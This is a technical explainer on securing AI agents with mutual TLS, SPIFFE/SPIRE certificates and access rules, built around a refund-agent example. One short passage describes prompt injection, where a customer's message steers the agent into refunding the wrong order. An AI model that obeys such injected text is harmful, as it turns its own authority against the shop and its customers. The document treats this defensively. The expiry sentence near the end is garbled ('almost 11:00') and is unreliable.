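# Mutual TLS and attribute-based access control for AI agents

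## Agents, certificates and access rules

Mutual TLS and attribute-based access control are two ways to control which programs may use which services on a network. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In mutual TLS (mTLS), the programs at both ends of a connection prove their identities to each other when they connect. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) then allows or denies each request that follows by applying a set of rules to facts about the caller, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Both techniques are older than today's AI agents. Companies now apply them to agents because agents have access to working systems, and a language model selects what they do with that access.

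Here, an agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. That count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

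### From model output to tool call

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out actions such as opening a network connection or moving money. That program sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools, with the name, purpose and arguments of each. When the model outputs a tool request in the agreed format, the program makes the call and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

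Suppose a shop's support staff use an agent for refunds. Dana, a support employee, opens ticket 812, in which a customer asks for a refund on order 4417, and gives the ticket to the agent. The agent's program passes the ticket's text to a language model, which outputs something like `refund(order=4417, amount=150)`. The program then sends a matching request to the shop's payments tool. This is a tool call, which is a request from an agent that reads or changes something outside the language model.

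This one call involves four separate parties. The model selected the action, but it has no credentials and often runs on another company's machines. The program around the model holds the credentials and makes the connection. Dana has the authority to handle the ticket but never contacts the payments tool herself. The payments tool can move the money, but it must decide whether to do so using only the request and any records it can look up.

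Distinguishing the model, the program and the user matters because each can go wrong separately. The model may pick the wrong order while the program works correctly. An intruder may take over the program and send calls that no model produced. Dana may ask for something she has no right to. Surapani and colleagues add the operator, here the shop, which configures the agent and may forbid things that a user requests. They assume that language models are unreliable, not malicious, and conclude that a system should treat a model's output only as an input to the access decision.

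Security engineers call a party that can hold permissions a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". If the refund agent logs in with Dana's password, the payments tool treats Dana as the principal and records the agent's refunds as hers.

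### Keys, signatures and certificates

A program can prove its identity with a pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The program generates both keys together, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. It uses the private key *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the message since. For keys of the recommended sizes, nobody knows a practical way to compute *sk* from *pk* or to forge a signature without *sk*.

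A digital signature lets a program prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. The other side sends a random number, the program signs it, and the other side verifies the signature. The number has to be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record a valid signature and replay it.

The exchange shows that the caller holds a certain key, but not whose key it is. That information comes from a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, usually with an expiry date. A certificate authority signs it. The verifier has decided in advance to trust this authority and already has its public key. A program can therefore check the certificates of thousands of strangers while storing only a few authorities' keys. However, whoever controls an authority can issue a certificate in any name that verifiers will accept from it. Browsers come with a list of authorities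 for public websites, and a company can run its own authority for its internal programs.

A website's certificate contains its domain name. Software inside a company needs another kind of name, and a widely used one is the SPIFFE ID (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), which has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. It identifies a workload, which is a running piece of software, such as a container or process, that can have its own identity. The refund agent's ID is `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`. The trust domain, `shop.example`, is the set of workloads whose identities one authority issues, and the path, `/agent/refund`, identifies the agent within it.

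The certificate authenticates only the workload, which is one running process. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a workload from that of a model (its trained weights), an agent (a configured deployment, with its instructions and tools) and a delegated grant (authority derived from a person or organization). One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and its instructions may change while its certificate stays valid. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". The payments tool can verify that it is connected to a genuine refund-agent process, but it has no guarantee about what that process will request next.

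Ordinary TLS uses certificates in only one direction. When a browser connects to a shop's website, the two sides exchange fresh random values. The server sends its certificate and, in the current version of the protocol, signs a record of the messages so far. The browser checks the certificate authority's signature, the certificate's dates, whether its name matches the address the user wanted, and the server's own signature. The two sides also derive secret keys from the same exchange and use them to encrypt everything that follows. The browser's checks confirm that it has reached the shop, but nothing in this process identifies the person using the browser.

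Checking only the server's certificate suits web shopping, where customers have no certificates and can log in with a password once the connection is encrypted. When the refund agent calls the payments tool, however, this leaves the caller unverified. That is worse than leaving the tool unverified, because the tool pays out money to whoever calls.

Many systems fill the gap with an API key, a long secret string that the caller sends with its requests. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Such a key is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked program that has the same key. The key can also leak from any system that handles the request, because it is sent each time it is used. A private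 key stays with its owner even when it is used, although an intruder on the owner's machine may still be able to steal it or sign with it.

### Authentication, authorization and least privilege

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. People often conflate the two, but Surapani and colleagues separate them because each corresponds to a different failure. An agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, the payments tool may have authenticated the refund agent but should still refuse a refund if the amount is too high or the order belongs to a different customer. Conversely, a rule about who may issue refunds offers little protection if any program can impersonate the refund agent.

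The principle of least privilege is the standard answer to how much an authenticated program should be allowed to do. It also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Levchenko's lecture *Principles* (2017) reproduces the page that states it: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They add that it reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

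Two other principles on the same page apply directly to agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a rule that grants access tends to block someone, who complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They observe that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, which is why access rules depend on authentication. They were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the caller's authority may have changed.

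Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A programmer can list in advance what a payroll program needs to read and write, but the refund agent's needs depend on the ticket, and the model chooses the steps during the task. Surapani and colleagues argue that broad permissions granted beforehand therefore suit agents badly, and that a system should grant authority when a specific action requires it. ABAC suits this approach well because its rules can refer to the details of a single request.

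Neither certificates nor access rules by themselves remove the risk of prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a line in a customer's message might tell the agent to refund a different order. An agent that complies still has a genuine certificate, but it has become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its own authority for a party that lacks it.

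### How organizations identify their agents now

Two figures from 2026 suggest that most organizations do not yet give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. They credit both figures to *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. They describe the shared keys as part of "the remainder", as if the two percentages were parts of one whole. Other accounts of the Gravitee report tie the 45.6% more narrowly to authentication between agents. If so, the two figures measure different things and should not be added together.

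Gravitee repeated its survey in October 2026 with 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that 17% of them give each agent its own identity. This is not clearly a fall from the earlier 21.9%, because treating agents as independent identities may not mean giving each agent its own. In the new survey, 58% of respondents had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, and only 6% could do so within an hour. Separate identities would help, because revoking a key that several agents share cuts all of them off.

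A much larger survey, by the API software company Postman, gives a somewhat better picture. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026), about a third of the companies surveyed have given every agent its own identity. The Japanese outlet ITmedia, in *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か* (2026), has the details. Of 8,953 developers, architects and executives, 39.7% reported that their organizations had not begun to work out credentials and identity for agents. Another 30.1% let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, and 22.1% keep credentials in environment variables or settings files. (Together with the third that give every agent its own identity, these shares total more than 100%, so the answers evidently overlap.)

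Companies that design their APIs before the software around them are more likely to give each agent an identity, but Help Net Security reports that they also let agents share ordinary credentials more often than other companies do. This is probably because they run more agents. Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only correlation.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 52% of organizations used workload identities for agents, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% used human users' identities. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some organizations must use more than one method. Of the respondents, 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need, which violates the principle of least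 privilege. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In a separate survey for the company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 44% of respondents use or plan to use static API keys.

Data from companies' systems may be better evidence than what managers report about their own companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that the firm Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Among organizations with any agents, the median had seven. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often use the API key of the employee who set them up, or access that the employee granted by clicking "allow". The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the employee's, and the agent may keep its access after the employee changes jobs.

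Companies with something to sell in this area produced or paid for all of these figures, which range from 17% to 52% depending on the question. Even by the most favorable figure, in a large share of organizations a service that receives a call cannot tell from the credential which agent sent it.

### The refund request

Suppose the shop improves on this by issuing its refund agent its own certificate. The payments tool then receives a request from a program that identifies itself as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`. The request is for a $150 refund on order 4417, and the program describes itself as working for Dana on ticket 812. The shop limits refunds to $200.

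Any program on the network could send those same words, so the payments tool can't rely on the name until the caller proves it. The fact that $150 is below $200 isn't enough to allow the call either, because order 4417 may be unrelated to ticket 812, or the ticket may belong to one of Dana's colleagues. Before it moves any money, the payments tool has to check who is calling and whether this call is allowed.

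## How two agents authenticate each other with mutual TLS

The payments tool can identify the caller before it accepts the refund request. When the refund agent opens a connection, the two programs first exchange a fixed series of messages called the handshake. During the handshake, they agree on encryption keys, and each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The payments tool is not an agent, but two agents that call each other go through the same steps.

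Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC 9846), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in July 2026, defines the current version of TLS. It describes itself as a minor, backward-compatible update of the earlier standard, RFC 8446.

The program around the language model carries out the handshake without involving the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) forbids giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could lead the model to disclose them.

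### The messages in order

| | Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ClientHello | agent | 32 random bytes, supported algorithms, the agent's half of a key exchange |
| 2 | ServerHello | tool | 32 random bytes, chosen algorithms, the tool's half of the key exchange |
| 3 | EncryptedExtensions | tool | remaining connection settings |
| 4 | CertificateRequest | tool | a request for the agent's certificate |
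| 5 | Certificate | tool | the tool's certificate and any that link it to an authority |
| 6 | CertificateVerify | tool | a signature over the handshake so far |
| 7 | Finished | tool | a checksum that requires the new shared keys |
| 8 | Certificate | agent | the agent's certificate and any that link it to an authority |
| 9 | CertificateVerify | agent | a signature over the handshake so far |
| 10 | Finished | agent | a checksum that requires the new shared keys |

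The first two messages give both programs a shared secret. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The agent picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, and the tool picks *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. An eavesdropper who has seen only the two transmitted numbers cannot practically compute this result with today's computers. X25519, a widely used method, applies the same idea to points on an elliptic curve. The programs derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and encrypt everything after the ServerHello.

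A shared secret doesn't identify either program, so an attacker between them could run one key exchange with the agent and another with the tool, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything they send each other. The certificates and signatures in the later messages prevent this.

Mutual TLS adds three messages to ordinary TLS. The tool sends a CertificateRequest, and the agent responds with a Certificate and a CertificateVerify. The CertificateRequest lists the signature algorithms the tool accepts and can also name acceptable certificate authorities. Because the tool authenticates first, the agent can check the tool's identity before revealing its own.

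A server can request a client certificate without requiring one. An agent without a suitable certificate replies with an empty Certificate message, and Rescorla lets the server either abort the handshake or continue without authenticating the client. The server has the same choice if it doesn't trust the authority behind a certificate. A payments tool that continues in these cases would complete handshakes with unauthenticated callers. In *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS*, a draft IETF standard, Salowey and Rosomakho (2026) call for servers that base access on certificates to require one during the handshake.

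### What the signature covers

A certificate is not secret, so anyone who has received the refund agent's certificate can send a copy of it. The CertificateVerify message is the proof that the sender also has the private key. The agent computes

`signature = Sign(sk, 64 spaces ‖ "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify" ‖ 0x00 ‖ H)`

`H = Hash(ClientHello ‖ ServerHello ‖ … ‖ tool's Finished ‖ agent's Certificate)`

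where `‖` joins two pieces end to end and `0x00` is a single zero byte. *H* is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any message changes. With the common hash function SHA-256 it is 32 bytes long, so the agent signs 64 + 33 + 1 + 32 = 130 bytes. The tool computes *H* from its own record of the conversation and verifies the signature with the public key in the agent's certificate. If verification fails, it must end the connection.

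The fixed parts of the signed text prevent a signature from being misused in another setting. In earlier versions of TLS, the server signed a message that began with the client's 32 random bytes, so an attacker acting as a client could choose how the signed message began. The 64 spaces now fill the positions where the client's and server's random bytes used to be. The text string differs between client and server, so nobody can pass off a signature from one role as one from the other.

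A copied certificate is therefore useless without the private key. A replayed signature fails too, because every ServerHello contains 32 new random bytes and a new key-exchange value, which change *H*.

A subtler attack relays a signature as the agent produces it. Suppose the refund agent connects to a rogue tool, which opens its own connection to the payments tool and forwards the agent's signature there. Verification fails because the agent's *H* includes the rogue tool's certificate and key-exchange value, while the payments tool's *H* includes its own. If the rogue tool instead forwarded every message unchanged in both directions, the handshake would succeed, but the rogue tool would lack the session keys and could not read or alter the traffic.

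The Finished message contains a message authentication code, a checksum that only a holder of a secret key can compute:

`verify_data = HMAC(finished_key, Hash(all messages so far, including CertificateVerify))`

The sender derives `finished_key` from the shared secret. A valid Finished message therefore confirms that both programs have the same keys and ties the identity in the certificate to those keys. It also exposes tampering with earlier messages, such as an attempt to make the two sides use a weaker algorithm.

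### The receiver's checks

The signature connects the caller to a certificate, but the payments tool must still decide whether to accept that certificate. Rescorla leaves most of this to other standards. Salowey and Rosomakho set rules for workloads in general, and SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* sets them for certificates that contain a SPIFFE ID. In order, the tool checks:

1. **The chain.** It reads the trust domain in the certificate's name, selects the authorities it trusts for that domain, and verifies each signature from the agent's certificate up to one of them. If it has no authorities for that domain, it rejects the caller.
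2. **The dates.** The current time must fall within the certificate's validity period.
3. **The permitted use.** The certificate must allow its key to sign handshakes and, if it lists purposes, to authenticate clients. It must not be an authority's certificate, which SPIFFE reserves for issuing others.
4. **The name.** There must be exactly one SPIFFE ID, with a path after the trust domain. SPIFFE rejects certificates with several such names because they complicate access rules and audits.
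5. **Whether that name belongs here.** `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund` must be among the callers that the payments tool expects.

The choice of authorities in the first check matters once a company trusts more than one trust domain. Suppose the shop also accepts agents from a delivery partner, `partner.example`. If the payments tool kept all trusted authorities in a single list, it would accept a certificate that the partner's authority issued in the name of the shop's refund agent. SPIFFE's Workload API specification therefore ties each set of authorities to one trust domain. Similarly, a rule in the fifth check that checks only for the path `/agent/refund` would also admit `spiffe://partner.example/agent/refund`.

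A shop that skips the fifth check allows any workload with a valid certificate to call the payments tool, such as the program that resizes product photos. Salowey and Rosomakho warn both servers and clients against this mistake. An agent that accepts any certificate from the company's certificate authority could send its refund requests to the wrong server. Standard certificate rules can separate clients from servers by purpose, but SPIFFE requires a certificate that lists purposes to include both, so only the name check prevents one agent from posing as another agent's tool.

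The name check is often harder for the client. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) notes that there is often no clear way to map the address a client wants to reach to the name in the server's certificate. Salowey and Rosomakho propose either putting the server's ordinary network name in the certificate alongside its workload name or configuring the client with the exact workload name to expect.

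After these checks, the tool must take the caller's identity from the certificate, not from a header in the request.

### What a completed handshake proves

If every check succeeds, the payments tool has verified that the other end of the connection could use a particular private key during this handshake, and that an authority it trusts for `shop.example` tied that key to the name `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`. Since only the two ends have the session keys, later data on the connection comes from the same party, and nobody on the network can read or change it. The agent has verified the payments tool's key and name in the same way.

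The handshake proves only that the other end holds the private key, so an intruder who has stolen the refund agent's key can complete it too. The thief can't use that key to impersonate the payments tool to the agent, or to decrypt conversations recorded earlier if both programs erased their temporary keys. If several copies of the agent share one key, the tool can't tell them apart, and Salowey and Rosomakho forbid unrelated workload instances from sharing keys. The other end may also be a proxy that decrypts the traffic and opens a second connection, in which case the handshake authenticates only the proxy.

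The agent can't tell from the handshake whether the tool has accepted its certificate. Rescorla points out that a server may silently treat a client as unauthenticated, so an agent that needs to know must find out from the application, for example when the tool refuses a request.

The handshake doesn't verify anything about the refund. Order 4417, ticket 812 and Dana's name arrive only in the request that follows, and TLS protects that request in transit without checking whether its contents are true. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend mutual TLS whenever agents call each other, but note that it doesn't show whether a delegated task is consistent with the sending agent's authority.

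### Data sent before authentication

TLS 1.3 normally authenticates both sides before they exchange application data, but it permits two exceptions. First, the payments tool may send data immediately after its own Finished message, before the agent's certificate arrives and the tool can verify who is receiving the data. This seldom matters for web-style services, which mostly wait for a request, but a tool that sent a list of recent refunds at this point would disclose it to anyone who connected.

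The second exception depends on session resumption, a shortcut for programs that have connected before. After a full handshake, the tool can give the agent a ticket linked to a secret key. When the agent reconnects, it presents the ticket, and both sides derive new session keys using that secret. Neither sends a certificate or a signature, and the tool relies on the identity it verified the first time. With some tickets, the agent may also send application data, called early data, in its first message.

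An attacker on the network can record early data and send it again. The agent encrypts this data before the tool has contributed any random bytes, so nothing in the data ties it to one connection. Rescorla lists transferring money among the actions that such a replay could duplicate. The standard requires at least that each running instance of a server accept the same early data no more than once. If the shop ran twelve instances of the payments tool and met only this minimum, a single $150 refund request could pay out twelve times, for a total of $1,800.

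A server can prevent replays of early data by using each ticket only once across all its instances, or by recording recent ClientHello messages and rejecting repeats. Both methods need shared records, which some operators don't keep, and the agent can't tell which protection is in place. Rescorla therefore requires TLS software to leave early data off unless an application turns it on, and allows clients to send it only if it is safe to repeat, so a refund agent should never use it for refunds.

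Disabling early data doesn't prevent every duplicate. If the connection fails before a reply arrives, the agent's program may resend the refund request over a new connection, and TLS will accept it as a new message. The payments tool needs its own safeguard, such as checking each refund's unique number so that it pays the refund only once.

### Failures in session resumption

Resumption has also allowed callers to bypass certificate checks in widely used software. *Resolving a Mutual TLS session resumption vulnerability* (Bullock, Mehra and Ghedini) describes a flaw at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites. Researchers from Paderborn University reported it on January 23, 2025. They set up two sites that both required client certificates, authenticated to the first and received a ticket. The second site accepted that ticket without checking whether their certificate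 was valid there.

The flaw came from how Cloudflare used its TLS library, which stores the client's certificate and the result of the original check with the session and doesn't repeat the check on resumption. The library lets an application keep different sites' sessions separate, but Cloudflare had set this up incorrectly. The company fixed the flaw within 32 hours by turning off resumption for every customer that used mutual TLS. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

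The web server nginx had a similar problem, tracked under the same identifier, CVE-2025-23419. nginx (2025) announced on February 5 that the flaw affected version 1.11.4 and later when built with OpenSSL and run with TLS 1.3 and session resumption. Versions 1.26.3 and 1.27.4 fix it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23419* adds that the affected sites had to share a network address and port, and that the default site had to check client certificates. For example, the shop might run a product catalog for partners and the payments tool on one nginx server, with different certificate authorities for each. A partner's agent could authenticate to the catalog and then use its session ticket to reach the payments tool.

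In both cases the attacker needed a valid certificate for one site to get into another. Cloudflare customers with a separate rule that checked the certificate's issuer were safe, because that rule still worked on resumed sessions. A payments tool that compares the caller's full SPIFFE ID with its list on every request should have similar protection, since the resumed session still contains the partner's certificate.

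Mehra's *mTLS client certificate revocation vulnerability with TLS Session Resumption* describes an earlier flaw, which Cloudflare discovered in December 2022. The company's firewall rules did not stop some clients with revoked certificates (ones their authority had cancelled before expiry) from resuming sessions. Session resumption can extend an old identity even when the software is correct. A ticket is valid for up to seven days, and a server may keep issuing new ones, so a session can outlast a certificate that expires after an hour. Rescorla recommends an overall limit that accounts for the certificate's lifetime and possible revocation.

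### The cost of a handshake

Setting up a connection takes one round trip for TCP, the protocol that carries TLS, and one more for the TLS handshake. Mutual authentication doesn't add a third round trip, because the connecting agent can send its certificate, signature, Finished message and first request together. It adds bytes to the handshake and one more signature, which the connecting agent computes and the other agent verifies.

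*PQC Migration* (Rahul, Hanawal and colleagues, 2026) measured complete mutual TLS handshakes between two containers on one computer. With conventional RSA certificates and X25519, a handshake took 4,345 bytes, and a connection including one small web request took about 16.5 milliseconds without added delay. The paper's processor-cycle counts include time spent waiting for the network, so they don't show how long the cryptography took, but it can't have taken longer than the 16.5 milliseconds. The paper didn't compare mutual with one-way TLS, so it's unclear how much the client's certificate adds to these figures.

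Network delay had a much larger effect. The same connection took 25 milliseconds with 1 millisecond of added delay, 98 with 10 and 217 with 25. In each case the extra time is about eight times the added delay, which suggests that most of it was spent waiting for messages. Connections also slowed when the network dropped packets, averaging 202 milliseconds at 5% packet loss.

Agent protocols have their own handshakes on top of TLS. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) reports how long an agent takes to learn what another program offers. With a 50-millisecond round trip, the older version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) needed three round trips and 230 milliseconds. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, needed one round trip and 61 milliseconds. These times leave out TCP and TLS, which would add about 100 milliseconds for each new connection. Authentication therefore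 adds noticeably to the startup time, but with the older version of MCP it takes less time than the protocol's own handshake.

The simplest way to save time is to keep the connection open. If the refund agent opens a new connection for each of 20 calls to the payments tool, it spends about two seconds on TCP and TLS at this distance, compared with a tenth of a second if it reuses one connection. Resumption saves less time because it avoids only the certificates and signatures, and the handshake still takes a full round trip unless the agent uses early data. For agents that handle money, turning resumption off and reusing open connections therefore seems worthwhile.

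The tool checks the agent's certificate only when the connection opens. The certificate may expire, or its authority may revoke it, while requests continue to arrive. TLS 1.3 has an optional way to ask for a certificate again during the connection, but Salowey and Rosomakho's draft doesn't cover it. The tool can simply close each connection by the time the certificate expires, so that the agent has to authenticate again.

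### Post-quantum certificates

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both the key exchange and the signatures in today's handshakes. The key exchange is the more urgent problem because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. A signature forged years later can't be used to impersonate an agent on a connection that has already closed.

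Switching to a post-quantum key exchange adds little connection time. Rahul and colleagues tested a hybrid that combines X25519 with ML-KEM-768, a standard post-quantum method, so that the connection stays secret as long as either one remains unbroken. Compared with X25519 alone, the hybrid increased the handshake from 4,345 to 6,646 bytes and the connection time from about 16.5 to 18.6 milliseconds. With 10 milliseconds of added delay, the hybrid and X25519 took practically the same time. ML-KEM-768 alone was slightly faster than X25519. The researchers caution that the performance of hybrids drops more on networks that lose many packets.

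Signatures are a bigger problem because of their size. Budzyn and colleagues report that a signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, compared with 64 bytes in ECDSA, a common method today. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) estimates that a chain of two certificates takes about 17,500 bytes with ML-DSA-65, the mid-sized version, compared with about 550 for a conventional chain. The 17,500 bytes include two signed timestamps of the kind public websites use. A company's internal certificates can omit them, which reduces the chain to roughly 10,900 bytes.

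In mutual TLS, each side sends such a chain and a CertificateVerify signature of 3,309 bytes. The total is about 28,000 bytes per handshake, more than six times what Rahul and colleagues measured with RSA. Sending this much data can slow the handshake. A sender typically transmits only about 14,600 bytes on a new connection before waiting for an acknowledgment, and the payments tool's share of the handshake would be close to or above that limit. Each side could save about 5,000 bytes if the shop's main authority signed agents' certificates directly, without an intermediate certificate.

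Computation is less of a concern with ML-DSA. *Post-Quantum Entropy as a Service for Embedded Systems* (2026) found that a small embedded device needed 194 milliseconds to verify a certificate chain with ECDSA but only 16.5 with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The device used DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections without TCP. SLH-DSA, another post-quantum standard, is much slower. The slowest handshakes in *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026) took on the order of seconds and used SLH-DSA for the server's own certificate. A server has to sign with its own key in every handshake, whereas a certificate authority signs only when it issues a certificate.

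Researchers are also trying to shrink the certificates. In one approach, Merkle tree certificates, an authority signs a large batch at once and gives each holder a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026) puts such a proof at 0.7 to 1 kilobyte, compared with 8 to 15 kilobytes for an ordinary ML-DSA chain, but describes the technique as still at the research stage.

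## Issuing certificates to agents and checking what they run

The handshake works only if the refund agent already has a certificate. Before issuing one, the shop's certificate authority must verify that the program requesting it is the refund agent, but the program doesn't yet have a certificate to prove this. The shop could store a password on the machine for the first request, but that password would be a bearer token, so anyone who copied it could obtain genuine certificates in the refund agent's name.

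Attestation, which is evidence about what a workload is and where it runs, avoids the need for a stored password. The authority checks this evidence before trusting the workload. The evidence comes from parties that already have records of the workload. A cloud provider records every machine it rents out, and an operating system records every process it runs.

### How SPIRE issues a first certificate

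SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, automates these checks. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* divides the work between a server, which signs the certificates for one trust domain, and a helper program on each machine that runs workloads. (The helper's official name is the SPIRE Agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

An administrator first registers the refund agent with the server:

```
spire-server entry create \
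    -parentID spiffe://shop.example/host/support-1 \
    -spiffeID spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund \
    -selector k8s:ns:support \
    -selector k8s:sa:refund-agent
```

This entry lets a process on the machine `support-1` have the refund agent's name if it runs in the `support` namespace under the `refund-agent` service account. Both labels come from Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. SPIFFE's term for these required properties is "selectors", and a process must match all of them.

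When the helper starts, it must prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it gets the machine's identity document and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. Elsewhere, the proof may be a key in a security chip or a token from Kubernetes. The helper must also verify the server, so an administrator gives it a copy of the server's authority certificate in advance. This copy isn't secret, but an attacker must not be able to replace it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a setting that skips this check but warns against using it outside testing, because an attacker on the network could then take control of the whole system.

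If the proof is valid, the server issues the helper a certificate. The helper uses it to open a mutual TLS connection to the server and downloads the registration entries for its machine. For each entry, the helper generates a key pair and has the server sign a certificate for the public key. It then stores the key pairs and certificates until a workload requests them.

When the refund agent starts, it requests a certificate from the helper through a local socket, which only programs on the same machine can use. It sends no password. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up properties such as the user account, file path and Kubernetes service account. If these match the registered selectors, the helper sends the agent the certificate and its private key.

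All of this depends on the machine being secure. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, points out that the helper's interface has no authentication of its own, so the helper and its workloads must share a machine. An intruder with full control of `support-1` could impersonate every workload registered there. Workloads on other machines would be safer, because the server sends each helper only the entries for its own machine.

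Attestation doesn't always remove the need for an initial secret. Where no cloud provider or security chip can confirm a machine's identity, an administrator can give the helper a secret called a join token. The token works only once, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists its default lifetime as 600 seconds.

By default, the SPIRE server acts as its own certificate authority, though a company can connect it to one it already runs. Public certificate authorities are a poor substitute because they certify public domain names, not internal names such as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund`, and some are phasing out client certificates. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, announced in 2025 that it would end support for client authentication in 2026, after Google Chrome changed its rules for the authorities it trusts.

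### The arithmetic of short lifetimes

SPIRE certificates last one hour by default. The helper replaces each one, with a new key, once half of that time has passed.

A short certificate lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. If an intruder copies a key at a random moment during its certificate's lifetime, the key stays usable for half that lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year certificate and 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate. With SPIRE, the average for a one-hour certificate rises to 45 minutes because the helper replaces the certificate after 30 minutes. The certificate in use therefore always has between 30 and 60 minutes left.

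An intruder who stays on the machine can collect each new key as it arrives, so short key lifetimes help only against someone who copied a key and no longer has access. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in a security chip or similar protected storage where possible, which makes them harder to copy.

Frequent renewal costs little. If 10,000 agents each renew every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, the server receives

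`10,000 requests / 1,800 seconds ≈ 5.6 requests per second`

By default, a SPIRE server accepts up to 500 signing requests a second from each network address. Cloudflare measured more than 10,000 signatures a second on a single processor core with ECDSA, SPIRE's default signature method. At that speed, signing 5.6 certificates a second takes less than a thousandth of one core's time. Five-minute certificates would raise the load to about 67 requests a second, which is still modest.

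The server also reads and writes to a database, which may become a bottleneck before signing does. *CRISP* (2024), a study of protected storage for cloud software, ran up to 15 SPIRE servers on one shared database and found that adding servers still increased the rate at which they signed certificates.

Outages are a better reason not to make lifetimes very short. With one-hour certificates, every running agent has at least 30 minutes left on its certificate when the server fails, so most short outages do no harm. (After repeated failures, the helper may wait up to four minutes before trying again, which slightly reduces this margin.) With five-minute certificates, some agents would lose access after two and a half minutes.

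### Expiry and revocation

Suppose the shop discovers that someone has just copied the refund agent's key. The shop could revoke the agent's certificate, but this works only if every service that might accept the certificate learns of the revocation and acts on it. Cloudflare's firewall rules sometimes failed to do so. Expiry is easier to enforce because a service needs only a correct clock.

Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. To cut off an agent in SPIRE, an administrator deletes its registration entry. The server reloads its entries every five seconds and the helper checks for changes just as often, so SPIRE should stop issuing certificates in that name within about ten seconds. But the stolen key still works until its certificate expires, which could be almost 11:00. At one $200 refund per second, a thief could pay out $720,000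 in an hour.

To respond faster, the payments tool can remove `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refund` from its list of permitted callers. The change takes effect on the next request if the tool checks the list every time. Removing the name also blocks the genuine refund agent, because the tool can't distinguish it from the thief. The shop can run the genuine agent under a new name, or wait for the stolen certificate to expire and then put the old name back on the list.

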